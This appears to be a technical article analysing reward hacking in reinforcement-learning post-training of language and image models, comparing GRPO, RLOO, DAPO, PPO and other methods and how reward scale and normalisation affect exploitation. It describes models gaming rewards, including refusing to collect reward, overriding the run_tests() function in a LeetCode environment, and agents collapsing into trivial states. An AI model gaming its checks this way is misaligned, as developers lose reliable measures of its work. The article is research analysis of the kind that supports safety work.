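For RLOO, Yao and colleagues point to its "precise leave-one-out advantages". With eight rollouts in a group, however, these equal the Dr. GRPO advantages times 8/7. More importantly, RLOO does not divide by the spread of the rewards, so its advantages stay in the reward's units, and here they were usually larger than GRPO's. All three methods nevertheless used the same learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

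Yao and colleagues also subtracted RLOO's KL penalty from each rollout's reward before computing advantages, whereas GRPO has the penalty as a separate term in the loss. The weight was 0.04 in both cases, but the penalty restrains RLOO less because it is weighed against reward differences of six points or more, compared with advantages that have a spread of 1 in GRPO.

They attribute DAPO's improvement with model size to its asymmetric clipping and suggest that only larger models can keep their responses diverse under it. But they list only one clipping value for DAPO, 0.2, and no experiment that varied it. They registered their rewards as plugins for Swift, a training library where the upper clipping limit is a separate option with a suggested value of 0.28 for DAPO. Dynamic sampling is also a separate option. The only DAPO option they list is the loss type, which changes how the loss averages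 over tokens, according to the library's guide to *DAPO*.

If they left the other options alone, their "DAPO" was GRPO with a different average. It would even have kept the KL penalty, which the published DAPO drops. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, writes out the two averages. With $\ell_{i,t}$ for the contribution of token $t$ in response $i$, and $|o_i|$ for the length of that response, they are

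$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} \ell_{i,t} \qquad\qquad \text{DAPO: } \frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t} \ell_{i,t}.$$

GRPO weights every response equally, while DAPO weights every token equally. In a group with one ten-token refusal and seven 100-token answers, the refusal gets 12.5 percent of the weight under GRPO but only 1.4 percent under DAPO. DAPO therefore reinforces the short exploit less directly, but it also pushes harder against the long answers, which have negative advantages. It's hard to say which effect is larger, and neither obviously explains why DAPO behaved like RLOO at 2B and like GRPO at 8B.

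Yao and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error intervals. If the 500 test queries are independent, the 95 percent margin on the difference between two hack rates is about 6 points. The gap of at least 14 points between RLOO and GRPO and DAPO's fall of 18.7 points from 2B to 4B are both well outside that margin. DAPO's lead over GRPO at 8B, of between 2.5 and 7.5 points, may be noise. The margin accounts only for the choice of test queries, not for variation between training runs. A collapse onto one phrase reinforces itself, so a run that happens to sample the phrase often in its first batches could end with a very different hack rate from a run with the same settings that samples it less.

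With this reward and this amount of training, the RLOO configuration produced more exploits than the GRPO configuration at every size. The experiment can't show whether the cause was the missing division, the position of the KL penalty or a learning rate that suited GRPO better. Running Dr. GRPO, and GRPO with the KL penalty inside the reward, would have separated the first two possible causes.

### How does the effect compare with a change of reward?

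In another experiment, Yao and colleagues kept GRPO and changed the reward. Their outcome-only reward pays 3 points for refusing a risky query and −3 for answering it. For a benign query, it pays 1.5 points for any answer and −1.5 for a refusal. On these numbers, a model that is unsure about a query should refuse whenever the probability $p$ that it is risky satisfies

$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

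Risky queries made up 36 percent of the training set, so a model that ignored every image and question would earn more by refusing every query than by answering every query. The reward favours the right decision only if the model can tell risky queries from the rest. This may partly explain why larger models had lower hack rates.

The answer-aware reward adds up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer, which a needless refusal rarely contains. A third version also pays for naming objects in the image and penalises words that appear neither in the reference answer nor in a list of those objects. On unambiguous queries, the hack rates were:

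| Model size | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward | Answer-aware reward with keyword check of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The keyword check made results slightly worse at every size, probably because a model can earn the extra points by mentioning objects without using them in its answer. On a separate chart task, replacing the keyword check with a judge model lowered the hack rate from 10.0 to 8.5 percent.

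At 2B, rewarding the answer's content lowered the hack rate by 17.1 points, which is similar to the gaps of 14 to 20 points between GRPO and the other two algorithms. At 8B, rewarding content made a difference of only 4.6 points, while RLOO and DAPO were about 22 points apart. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the algorithm matters at least as much as the reward.

The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because they used different training and test queries, different starting models and different training lengths (five passes through the data for the reward experiment, two for the algorithms). More importantly, Yao and colleagues compared the rewards within a plausible range but compared the algorithms only on a reward that no developer would choose. GRPO's hack rate was about 50 percent on that reward and 14.5 percent on the answer-aware reward with the 8B model.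 Even allowing for the different queries, this suggests that the choice of reward would have had a larger effect if they had tested a wider range. They didn't train RLOO or DAPO on the more realistic rewards, so the paper doesn't show how much the algorithm matters with those rewards.

### PPO, A2C and GRPO with a learned reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared PPO, A2C and GRPO on a more ordinary kind of flawed reward. They trained a reward model, a network that scores responses, on human preferences and used its scores as the proxy reward. As a stand-in for the true reward, they used the win rate, which is how often GPT-5-nano preferred the trained model's response to that of the model before reinforcement learning. In a sample of 200 comparisons, two human annotators each agreed with GPT-5-nano about 75 percent of the time.

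Here exploitation shows up as a rising proxy reward and a falling win rate. In one case, a user asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, and a small model that they had trained with PPO produced a string of grand technical words with no meaning. Some runs went on to collapse, meaning that the proxy reward fell as well. A collapse is a failure of training, since the policy no longer gets even the reward it is optimising. Without any changes to the reward, Fu and colleagues found:

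| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Exploitation | Exploitation, then collapse | Mild exploitation late in training |
| Gemma2-9B | Exploitation, then collapse | Exploitation, then collapse | Mild exploitation late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Exploitation, then collapse | No clear exploitation | Sustained exploitation; win rate fell from 68% to 52% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | No sustained exploitation | No sustained exploitation | No sustained exploitation |

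GRPO looks safest on the two Gemma models, but on Llama it exploited the reward while A2C did not. GRPO's learning rate on Llama was 20 times A2C's, however, so A2C may have avoided exploiting the reward because its policy barely changed. The fairest comparison is between PPO and GRPO on Gemma2-9B, where both used the same policy learning rate and trained for the same fraction of the data. PPO's win rate fell to zero there, while GRPO's declined only slightly.

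Learning rate can't fully explain the results either. Fu and colleagues gave GRPO its highest learning rate on Qwen, again 20 times PPO's, and GRPO improved steadily to a win rate of about 84 percent. They also trained a separate reward model from each base model, so results in the same row of the table share a reward, while the reward's flaws change from row to row along with the model.

The paper attributes the failures of PPO and A2C to the critic. Large rewards make the critic's predictions inaccurate, and the resulting advantages cause excessively large policy updates. One result supports this explanation: on the Gemma models, squashing the reward into a bounded range helped PPO and A2C much more than GRPO, which has no critic. The explanation is reasonable for the collapses but less convincing for exploitation, because an accurate critic would also favour responses that the reward model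 overrates.

Models trained with GRPO also exploit flawed rewards in other settings. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports that models learned the same loophole under RLOO and GRPO, with the same rise in a score that tracks reliance on shortcuts. The experiment tested a detector of exploitation, so it doesn't establish which algorithm leads to more of it.

### Rankings by quality

Yao and colleagues say that DAPO's change of rank agrees with an earlier finding in Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) that the ranking of algorithms changes with model size. Li built a common framework for 51 training algorithms and compared eight of them on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. One of them, SimPO, learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model or a reference policy. At 1.5B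 it scored 38.7 percent, well below supervised fine-tuning (imitation of good answers) at 54.4 percent. At 7B it came first with 85.8 percent, and supervised fine-tuning came last with 76.4 percent.

This is weak evidence that the ranking of GRPO, RLOO and DAPO changes. Li did not run online reinforcement learning on models larger than 1.5B parameters, because it needed twice as many processors, and the eight algorithms tested did not include RLOO or DAPO. Li also measured accuracy on a fairly reliable test, and an algorithm that learns well from a good reward may learn just as well from a flawed one.

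Much of the reversal comes from formatting. Li's main score counts an answer only if it appears in the required format. Under a more lenient score at 7B, SimPO was 4.9 points lower and supervised fine-tuning was 3.9 points higher, leaving them nearly equal at about 81 and 80 percent. Since changing the scoring rule removed most of the gap between these algorithms, rankings by hack rate probably also depend on the judge's definition of hacking.

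Li's experiments are more useful for showing how much noise and implementation details affect scores. Two variants of GRPO that differ in whether the loss works on individual tokens or whole responses scored 32.5 and 19.9 percent with a 0.5B model. So the unusual averaging in Yao and colleagues' version of DAPO could plausibly have had a large effect by itself. Li also found that a bug in how the code handled random seeds had made supposedly independent runs identical. After Li fixed it, two runs of direct preference optimisation (DPO), another method that learns from pairs of responses, scored 16.5 and 12.4 percent with a 3B model and identical settings.

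*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 runs with a 2B model. The researchers tested several learning rates and KL weights for each algorithm, then compared the best configurations by win rate and by overlap with reference summaries. DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline and best-of-N cloning were among the leaders, and PPO was not. Best-of-N cloning is a simple form of expert iteration, in which the model repeatedly samples responses and learns to imitate the highest-scoring ones.

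This ranking of quality doesn't show which algorithms exploited the reward model more. An algorithm can have a low win rate because it exploited the reward model or because it learned very little. Spangher and colleagues warn that some runs earned artificially high rewards by producing the same output repeatedly, but they don't report how often this happened with each algorithm. Choosing the best configuration also hides the runs in which an algorithm went wrong.

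Their sweeps do show why a shared learning rate is a poor basis for comparison. In training a helpful and harmless assistant, the best rate for their actor-critic method was ten times that for REINFORCE, so comparing the two at either rate would have put one at a disadvantage.

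## How does the scale of the reward change what is learned?

Multiplying every reward by 100, so that a passed test gives 100 points instead of 1, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Every policy's expected reward is also multiplied by 100, so the policies keep their ranking. Whether the change affects training depends on the algorithm.

In REINFORCE, multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ multiplies an average-reward baseline by $c$ as well, so the advantage becomes $c(R_t - b_t)$ and a plain gradient step becomes $c$ times as long. The same holds for RLOO, so with either method doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards $\sigma$, which also grows by a factor of $c$:

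$$A_i = \frac{c\,r_i - c\,\bar r}{c\,\sigma + \epsilon} \approx \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. As long as the spread is much larger than $\epsilon$, the factor $c$ cancels and GRPO's advantages stay the same.

The scale of the reward affects the best policy when the objective has a second term that does not scale with the reward. In the three-response example, an agent with an entropy bonus at a temperature of 1 chooses the exploit 51 percent of the time. If the designer multiplies the rewards by ten without changing the temperature, the agent chooses the exploit 99.3 percent of the time, as it would if the temperature had fallen to 0.1 instead. Larger rewards weaken a KL penalty in the same way in REINFORCE and RLOO, but not in standard GRPO.

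### A group of eight

Suppose the refusal reward of Yao and colleagues is applied to a group of eight responses. One is the exact refusal phrase, worth 5 points, and the other seven are short ordinary answers worth −1 each. The mean reward is −0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 2.12.

| Method | Exploit | Each other response | Exploit, rewards 100 times smaller | Each other response, rewards 100 times smaller |
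|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.47 | −0.35 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| Dr. GRPO | +5.25 | −0.75 | +0.053 | −0.0075 |
| RLOO | +6.00 | −0.86 | +0.060 | −0.0086 |

The stabilising constant has little effect here. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets it to $10^{-4}$ in one training set-up. At that value, shrinking the rewards a hundredfold lowers GRPO's advantage for the exploit only from 2.475 to 2.463. The original rewards would have to be about 21,000 times smaller before the constant halved the advantage.

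Within this group, the updates all point in the same direction. Each RLOO advantage is 2.42 times the GRPO one, so a different learning rate would remove the difference. But suppose the batch also includes a second prompt, whose group has the same pattern except that the best response leads the others by 0.06 points instead of 6. RLOO gives the first group a hundred times the weight of the second, while GRPO weights them equally, so no single learning rate would make the two updates match.

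### What the optimiser cancels

Developers rarely apply a plain gradient step. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon_{\text{Adam}}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate (and $m$ and $v$ include a correction for the first few steps). A constant factor on the rewards multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$, so it drops out. If Yao and colleagues used Adam, RLOO's larger advantages probably lengthened its steps by much less than the factor of 2.42 suggests.

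Adam cancels the reward's scale only if that scale stays constant. With common settings, $m$ averages over about ten steps and $v$ over about a thousand. If one parameter's gradient has long been steady and a single batch then produces a gradient 100 times as large, that step is about 3.3 times the usual length. Afterwards $m$ soon recovers but $v$ stays high, so for hundreds of steps ordinary batches move the parameter only about a third as far as before. A rare, very large reward can therefore slow later learning as well as dominate its own batch. Per-group normalisation prevents most such jumps because it brings each group to the same scale before the optimiser step.

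Gradient clipping, which shortens the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a fixed limit, makes the absolute scale of the reward matter again. It is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios. Li and colleagues used a limit of 1 in both of their set-ups. With that limit, if two batches have gradients of lengths 0.2 and 0.8, both pass unchanged, and the second counts four times as much as the first. If the rewards are 100 times larger, the lengths are 20 and 80, clipping shortens both to 1, and the two batches count equally. Adam can't restore the original proportion because clipping happens first.

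A critic is also sensitive to scale because it is trained to minimise a squared error. Rewards ten times larger can make its loss a hundred times larger, while the policy's loss grows tenfold at most. If the two share layers of a network, the critic's gradient can outweigh the policy's in those layers. Many PPO implementations normalise advantages across the batch, which keeps the scale of the policy's loss steady but doesn't shrink the critic's targets. GRPO and RLOO avoid this problem because they have no critic.

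### The largest possible advantage

GRPO's +2.47 in the group of eight is the largest advantage that any response can get in a group of that size. Li and colleagues prove that in a group of $K$ rollouts

$$|A_i| \le \frac{K-1}{\sqrt K},$$

which is 2.47 for $K = 8$ and 3.75 for $K = 16$. The reason is that one extreme reward also inflates the standard deviation. Write $e_i$ for a reward's distance from the group mean. These distances sum to zero, so $e_i$ is minus the sum of all the others, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

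$$e_i^2 \le (K-1)\sum_{j\ne i} e_j^2 = (K-1)\big[(K-1)\sigma^2 - e_i^2\big].$$

Solving for $e_i/\sigma$ gives the bound. If the refusal phrase received 5,000 points instead of 5, its GRPO advantage would still be 2.47, while its RLOO advantage would rise from 6 to 5,001. Normalisation therefore offers some protection against a reward model that occasionally gives a score that is far too high.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the advantage depends only on how many rollouts pass. If $k$ of $K$ pass, each passing rollout gets

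$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}.$$

For a group of 16, with a pass worth one point more than a failure:

| Passing rollouts | GRPO advantage of each | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

When GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, an exploit that is the only passing rollout in its group gets 3.9 times the advantage of an exploit that is one of eight passing rollouts. Without the division, the ratio is 1.9. So GRPO reinforces a newly found exploit most strongly on hard prompts, where no honest attempt has passed. It does the same for a rare honest success, which is usually why people want this behaviour.

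### Trivial differences in image generation

The division that limits extreme rewards also enlarges tiny differences between rewards. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well an image fits its prompt. Four images that score 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 get GRPO advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four that score 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 get the same advantages, although the gaps between their scores are a tenth as large and may be noise.

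Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward exploitation in image generators. They point out that the gradient contains a factor of $1/\sigma$, so groups with nearly identical scores produce updates out of proportion to any real difference in quality. Random differences would mostly average out over many groups, but a small consistent bias would not. If a reward model scores darker images 0.001 higher than otherwise equal ones, GRPO pushes towards darkness as hard as it would for a difference of 0.1.

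The experiments trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. When the reward came from HPSv2, a model that predicts human preferences, scores kept rising, but image quality began to collapse at around step 160, with severe oversaturation. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores and was exploited earlier, as the explanation predicts, but the two reward models also differ in many other ways.

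As a remedy, Wang and colleagues replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats in pairwise comparisons. They measured how well the images followed 600 test prompts, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge:

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 |
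| Win rates from a separate pairwise model | 69.5 |

Converting the same scores to win rates added 0.7 points and greatly reduced the drift towards darkness in the published sample images. The other 5.1 points came with a change of reward model.

These results don't establish that the enlarged differences caused the exploitation, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation. If eight images have a strict ranking, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in equal steps and their advantages from −1.43 to +1.43, whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all. The conversion to win rates removes the relative size of the gaps within a group, including outliers. The evidence of exploitation is also mostly visual. All four of the paper's automatic image-quality scores were higher after HPSv2 training than before.

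A direct test would compare training with and without the division, on the same reward. Two projects dropped the division but also changed something else. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removed it because it "amplifies the noise in dense rewards", meaning graded scores rather than pass or fail. Their method, Darling, also multiplies each response's quality score by a measure of how much the response differs from others in its group. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts with eight responses each. Darling won 55.2 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 48.7 percent for GRPO, and produced 5.5 distinct answers per prompt on a test of variety, against 2.1. The diversity reward could account for all of the difference on both tests.

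Dropping the per-group division makes training sensitive to the reward's scale again, so Sun and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. This cancels a constant factor but still lets groups with large gaps count for more than groups with small ones. They also raise the size of each centred reward to a power greater than one. In their CLIPScore example, removing the per-group division gives the group with larger gaps ten times the weight of the other, and squaring the differences would make it a hundred times. FLUX.1-dev trained with both changes scored 0.67 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, compared with 0.54 for a GRPO baseline.

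### The Dark Room experiments

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, made the direct comparison with language-model agents. The agents, built on Qwen3 models, play ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks in which success pays 10 points and failure 0. Early in training, success is rare. Wang therefore added a small reward for predicting the next observation. If $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy of the prediction at step $t$, between 0 and 1, the extra reward at that step is

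$$\lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

Over an episode, every term cancels except the first and the last, so the total looks harmless because it can't exceed 0.1, or 1 percent of the reward for success.

Now take a group in which every attempt fails. The task reward is the same for all of them and disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. Setting aside a small penalty for invalid actions, only the prediction reward is left. With $s_i$ for the total change in accuracy over attempt $i$,

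$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s + \epsilon} \approx \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ cancels, so a reward the designer meant as a hint becomes the whole training signal. The effect was stronger in practice because the training code normalised over individual steps instead of whole attempts. A group of four attempts supplied up to 200 values, which limits the size of an advantage to $(n-1)/\sqrt n$, or about 14. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in size.

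The 4-billion-parameter agents ended with these success rates, averaged over the last six checks during training:

| Prediction reward | Division by the standard deviation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 49.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% |
| Yes | No | 51.6% |
| No | No | 52.6% |
| Yes | Yes, after discarding groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |

Agents collapsed only when the prediction reward, the division and the all-fail groups were combined. The collapsed agents had settled into situations where nothing surprising happened. They predicted every observation correctly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. Cutting $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't prevent this. Advantages stayed at about the same size, and success ended at 1 percent or less. Removing the division after the collapse didn't help either.

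In another run, Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied as much but the agent couldn't influence. Success fell to 23.4 percent rather than zero. So amplified noise harms learning, but the complete collapse also required a signal the agent could influence.

Unlike the points in CoastRunners, Wang's reward ranked the better behaviour higher. An agent that finishes the task earns about 10 points, while one that only predicts well, as the collapsed policy does, earns at most 0.1. The normalisation still led training to the worse behaviour. This is a single-author preprint and most of its conditions have one seed, but the fall from about 50 percent to 1 percent is far larger than the measurement noise, and the collapse recurred with 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

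Removing the division also has a drawback, because groups with similar rewards then contribute very little while other terms in the loss keep their full strength. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by the variance of their rewards and found that the gradient from the task shrank as the variance fell, while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed flat. They propose training only on the prompts with the highest variance. This would exclude many prompts whose rewards differ only trivially, but it would keep the group of eight above, where the variance is large because one response used the exploit.

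### How large should a penalty be?

Developers who can detect an exploit often give it a negative reward. With standard-deviation normalisation, the size of that penalty matters less than one might expect. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could exploit by supplying its own test function. A response that passed earned 3.5 points, and a well-formed response that failed earned 0.5. In experiments on allocating a limited checking budget, they usually gave a detected exploit −2.5 points. In one run they gave it −0.25 instead. This also suppressed exploitation, and the hack rate fell from about a quarter at the start to below 2 percent in the last ten of 40 steps.

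Suppose that a group of 16 contains four exploits, all detected, and twelve failures:

| Reward for a detected exploit | Its advantage with the division | Its advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no penalty) | +1.68 | +2.25 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | −1.68 | −0.56 |
| −2.5 | −1.68 | −2.25 |

With the division, a reward even slightly below that of a failure fully reverses the advantages, unless the difference is close to $\epsilon$. Without the division, the milder penalty has a quarter of the effect.

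The equality is exact only when the group has two reward values. If four of the failures were instead honest solutions worth 3.5 points, the exploits' advantages would be −0.88 with the small penalty and −1.37 with the large one. The penalty's size would then matter, though less than one would expect from the raw penalties. The experiment was a single run in one environment, so it shows that a small penalty can be enough, but not how often. However, Li and colleagues recorded their prediction that the small penalty would work before starting the run.

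Because advantages are bounded, a penalty of −1,000 discourages the penalized response little more than one of −10. If one rollout in a group of eight gets an enormous negative reward, its advantage approaches −2.47 and every other advantage approaches +0.35. The differences between the other rollouts nearly disappear, so the update reinforces any exploits that the detector missed about as much as the honest attempts.

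### Reward clipping and PopArt

Reward scale was a problem before language-model training. DeepMind's original DQN learned dozens of Atari games with one set of hyperparameters, although some games award single points and others thousands. Its designers clipped every reward to between −1 and +1, which kept errors and gradients at a similar size across games.

Unlike multiplying rewards by a constant, clipping them can change which behaviour is best. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points, and four ghosts eaten in a row are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. After clipping, each pellet or ghost counts for 1, so an agent would prefer five pellets, worth 50 points, to four ghosts, worth 3,000. The clipped reward and the game score are a hackable pair, as Skalse and colleagues define the term. Clipping makes an exploit that yields one huge reward less attractive, but it makes exploits that collect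 many small rewards, such as the CoastRunners boat's, relatively more attractive.

PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2016, rescales what the network has to predict and leaves the rewards themselves alone. It tracks the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the critic's targets and trains the network on normalised targets. The prediction in real points is

$$V(s) = \sigma\,\big(w^\top h(s) + b\big) + \mu,$$

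where $h(s)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. Updating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to new values $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ would by itself change every prediction. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the final layer at the same moment:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}.$$

Substituting these values gives the same $V(s)$ as before. Because one shift and one scale apply to all targets at a given time, a ghost still counts for more than a pellet. PopArt therefore doesn't correct a flawed reward. If circling the lagoon earns more than finishing the race, it still does after rescaling.

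### Bounded rewards for language models

Reward models for language have no natural scale, and exploitation often pushes their scores far above anything in their training data. Fu and colleagues, who compared PPO, A2C and GRPO on a learned reward, recommend a reward that is bounded, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward, passes the difference between a response's score and that of a reference response through the logistic function $S$:

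$$r_{\text{shaped}} = S(r - r_{\text{ref}}), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

For a reward model trained on pairwise preferences in the usual way, $S(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ is the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. When there are several reference responses, the method averages the results.

The shaping removes most of the gain from raising an already high score. Improving from 0 to 2 points above the reference raises the shaped reward by 0.38, from 0.50 to 0.88, while improving from 6 to 8 raises it by only 0.002. If the reward model is least reliable at extreme scores, the policy should have the least incentive to seek them. The shaping doesn't change which response to each prompt scores highest, so a policy with unlimited training would still find that response. But it can change the ranking of policies that produce a mixture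 of responses. A policy that scores 8 half the time and 0 otherwise has a higher average raw score than one that always scores 3 (4 against 3), but a lower average shaped reward (0.75 against 0.95).

For PPO and A2C, bounded rewards also keep the critic's targets in a narrow range. GRPO's lack of a critic is only one possible reason why bounding helped it less on the Gemma models. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the spread of each group's rewards. In the earlier group of eight, one response scores 8 above the reference and seven score 6. Logistic shaping shrinks the best response's RLOO advantage from 2 to 0.002, but its GRPO advantage stays at 2.47 because the division cancels the shrinkage. Wang draws the same lesson from the Dark Room runs, where a strict limit on the total prediction reward didn't limit the advantages. A developer who wants a bounded reward to restrain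 GRPO would have to remove the per-group division or, as Sun and colleagues did, divide by the spread of the whole batch.

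## What decides whether an agent finds the flaw at all?

On-policy methods such as GRPO, RLOO and PPO learn only from what the current policy produces, so a loophole has no direct effect on training until the agent uses it, however large the reward. Once an exploit is in the batch, reward scale and normalisation affect how strongly the update reinforces it.

### The LeetCode environment

Li and colleagues tested penalties on programming problems from an environment that Wong and colleagues built to study how exploits emerge. The environment uses medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The prompt names `run_tests()` as the function that will evaluate the solution, but leaves out that a response can define its own `run_tests()`, which then replaces the real one and decides the reward.

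Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B exploited this loophole, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of its responses. After 200 steps of GRPO, it exploited it in about 79 percent of its responses to test problems. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem but also replaced the test function. The test problems gave the function various names, so the model had not just memorised one line of code. Models trained with the loophole closed had a hack rate of about zero.

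Exploits took over after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. Each step used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 prompts. At the starting rate, the chance that a step includes at least one attempt is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0009)^{256} \approx 0.21.$$

The chance of at least one attempt in the first ten steps is 90 percent, and by step 80 the model would have made about 18 attempts even if the rate had never risen. Even if only a third of the attempts worked, the chance of a successful exploit within 30 steps would be about 90 percent. So the model probably found the exploit early, and most of the delay before the exploit took over was the time needed to reinforce it.

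The delay is much shorter when exploits are common from the start. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), wrong answers that the checker accepted rose from 39 percent of responses before GRPO to 97 percent after training on 320 rollouts. The LeetCode runs needed more than 20,000 rollouts.

### Why reinforcement can take so long

The three-response example can show where such a delay might come from. The model starts with a probability of 0.5 for the wrong answer, 0.499 for the honest attempt and 0.001 for the exploit, and their average proxy rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score, or logit, $\theta_a$ for each response $a$, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_a = e^{\theta_a} / \sum_b e^{\theta_b}$. The exact policy gradient is then

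$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = p_a\,(r_a - J),$$

where $J$ is the policy's average proxy reward, 0.2505 at the start. The exploit has the largest advantage, but the gradient multiplies that advantage by the exploit's tiny probability.

The natural gradient removes this factor. It measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, not by how much its parameters change, and here it moves each logit by $r_a - J$. With a learning rate of 1, the first step changes the logits as follows:

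| Response | Starting probability | Change under the policy gradient | Change under the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | −0.1253 | −0.2505 |
| Honest attempt | 0.499 | +0.1245 | +0.2495 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | +0.00075 | +0.7495 |

Under the natural gradient, the exploit's probability rises relative to the honest attempt's from the first step. The honest attempt's probability peaks at about 0.92 after six steps, and the exploit's passes one half after thirteen.

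Under the ordinary policy gradient, the honest attempt reaches a probability of 0.9 after about 13 steps and 0.99 after about 110. The exploit falls behind it and starts to gain on it only when

$$p_x(1 - p_x) > \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_h\, p_w.$$

Once the honest attempt dominates, this means the exploit must be about half as common as the wrong answer. By then both are extremely rare. The exploit's probability reaches its minimum, below one in 30,000, after about 20,000 steps, and the exploit becomes dominant after roughly 80,000. Both methods optimize the same proxy from the same starting point and end at the exploit. But if training stopped after 200 steps, one method would produce an honest model and the other an exploiting model.

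The unit of a step is arbitrary here, so these counts can't be compared directly with the 80 to 100 steps in the LeetCode runs. The plateau is a known property of softmax policies. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) relies on the fact that the length of the gradient is at least the probability of the best action times the remaining shortfall in reward. In this example, the exploit is the best action according to the proxy, and this lower bound starts at 0.00075. The version of the algorithm that learns from sampled actions has the same plateaus.

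### What changes in real training

PPO falls somewhere between the ordinary policy gradient and the natural gradient. Its first step on a fresh batch is an ordinary policy-gradient step, because the new and old policies are still identical and clipping has no effect. A rare response therefore still gets only a small push on average. But when the exploit appears in a batch, further steps on that batch can raise its probability up to the same percentage limit, set by clipping, whether it started at one in ten or one in a thousand. This equal relative gain for rare and common responses resembles the effect of the natural gradient.

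The earlier estimate that the exploit's probability would pass one half after 35 batches assumed that every batch contains the exploit and raises its probability by 20 percent. With 256 rollouts per batch and a starting probability of 0.001, most early batches don't contain the exploit. Even if its probability never falls between the batches that do, passing one half takes about 51 batches on average.

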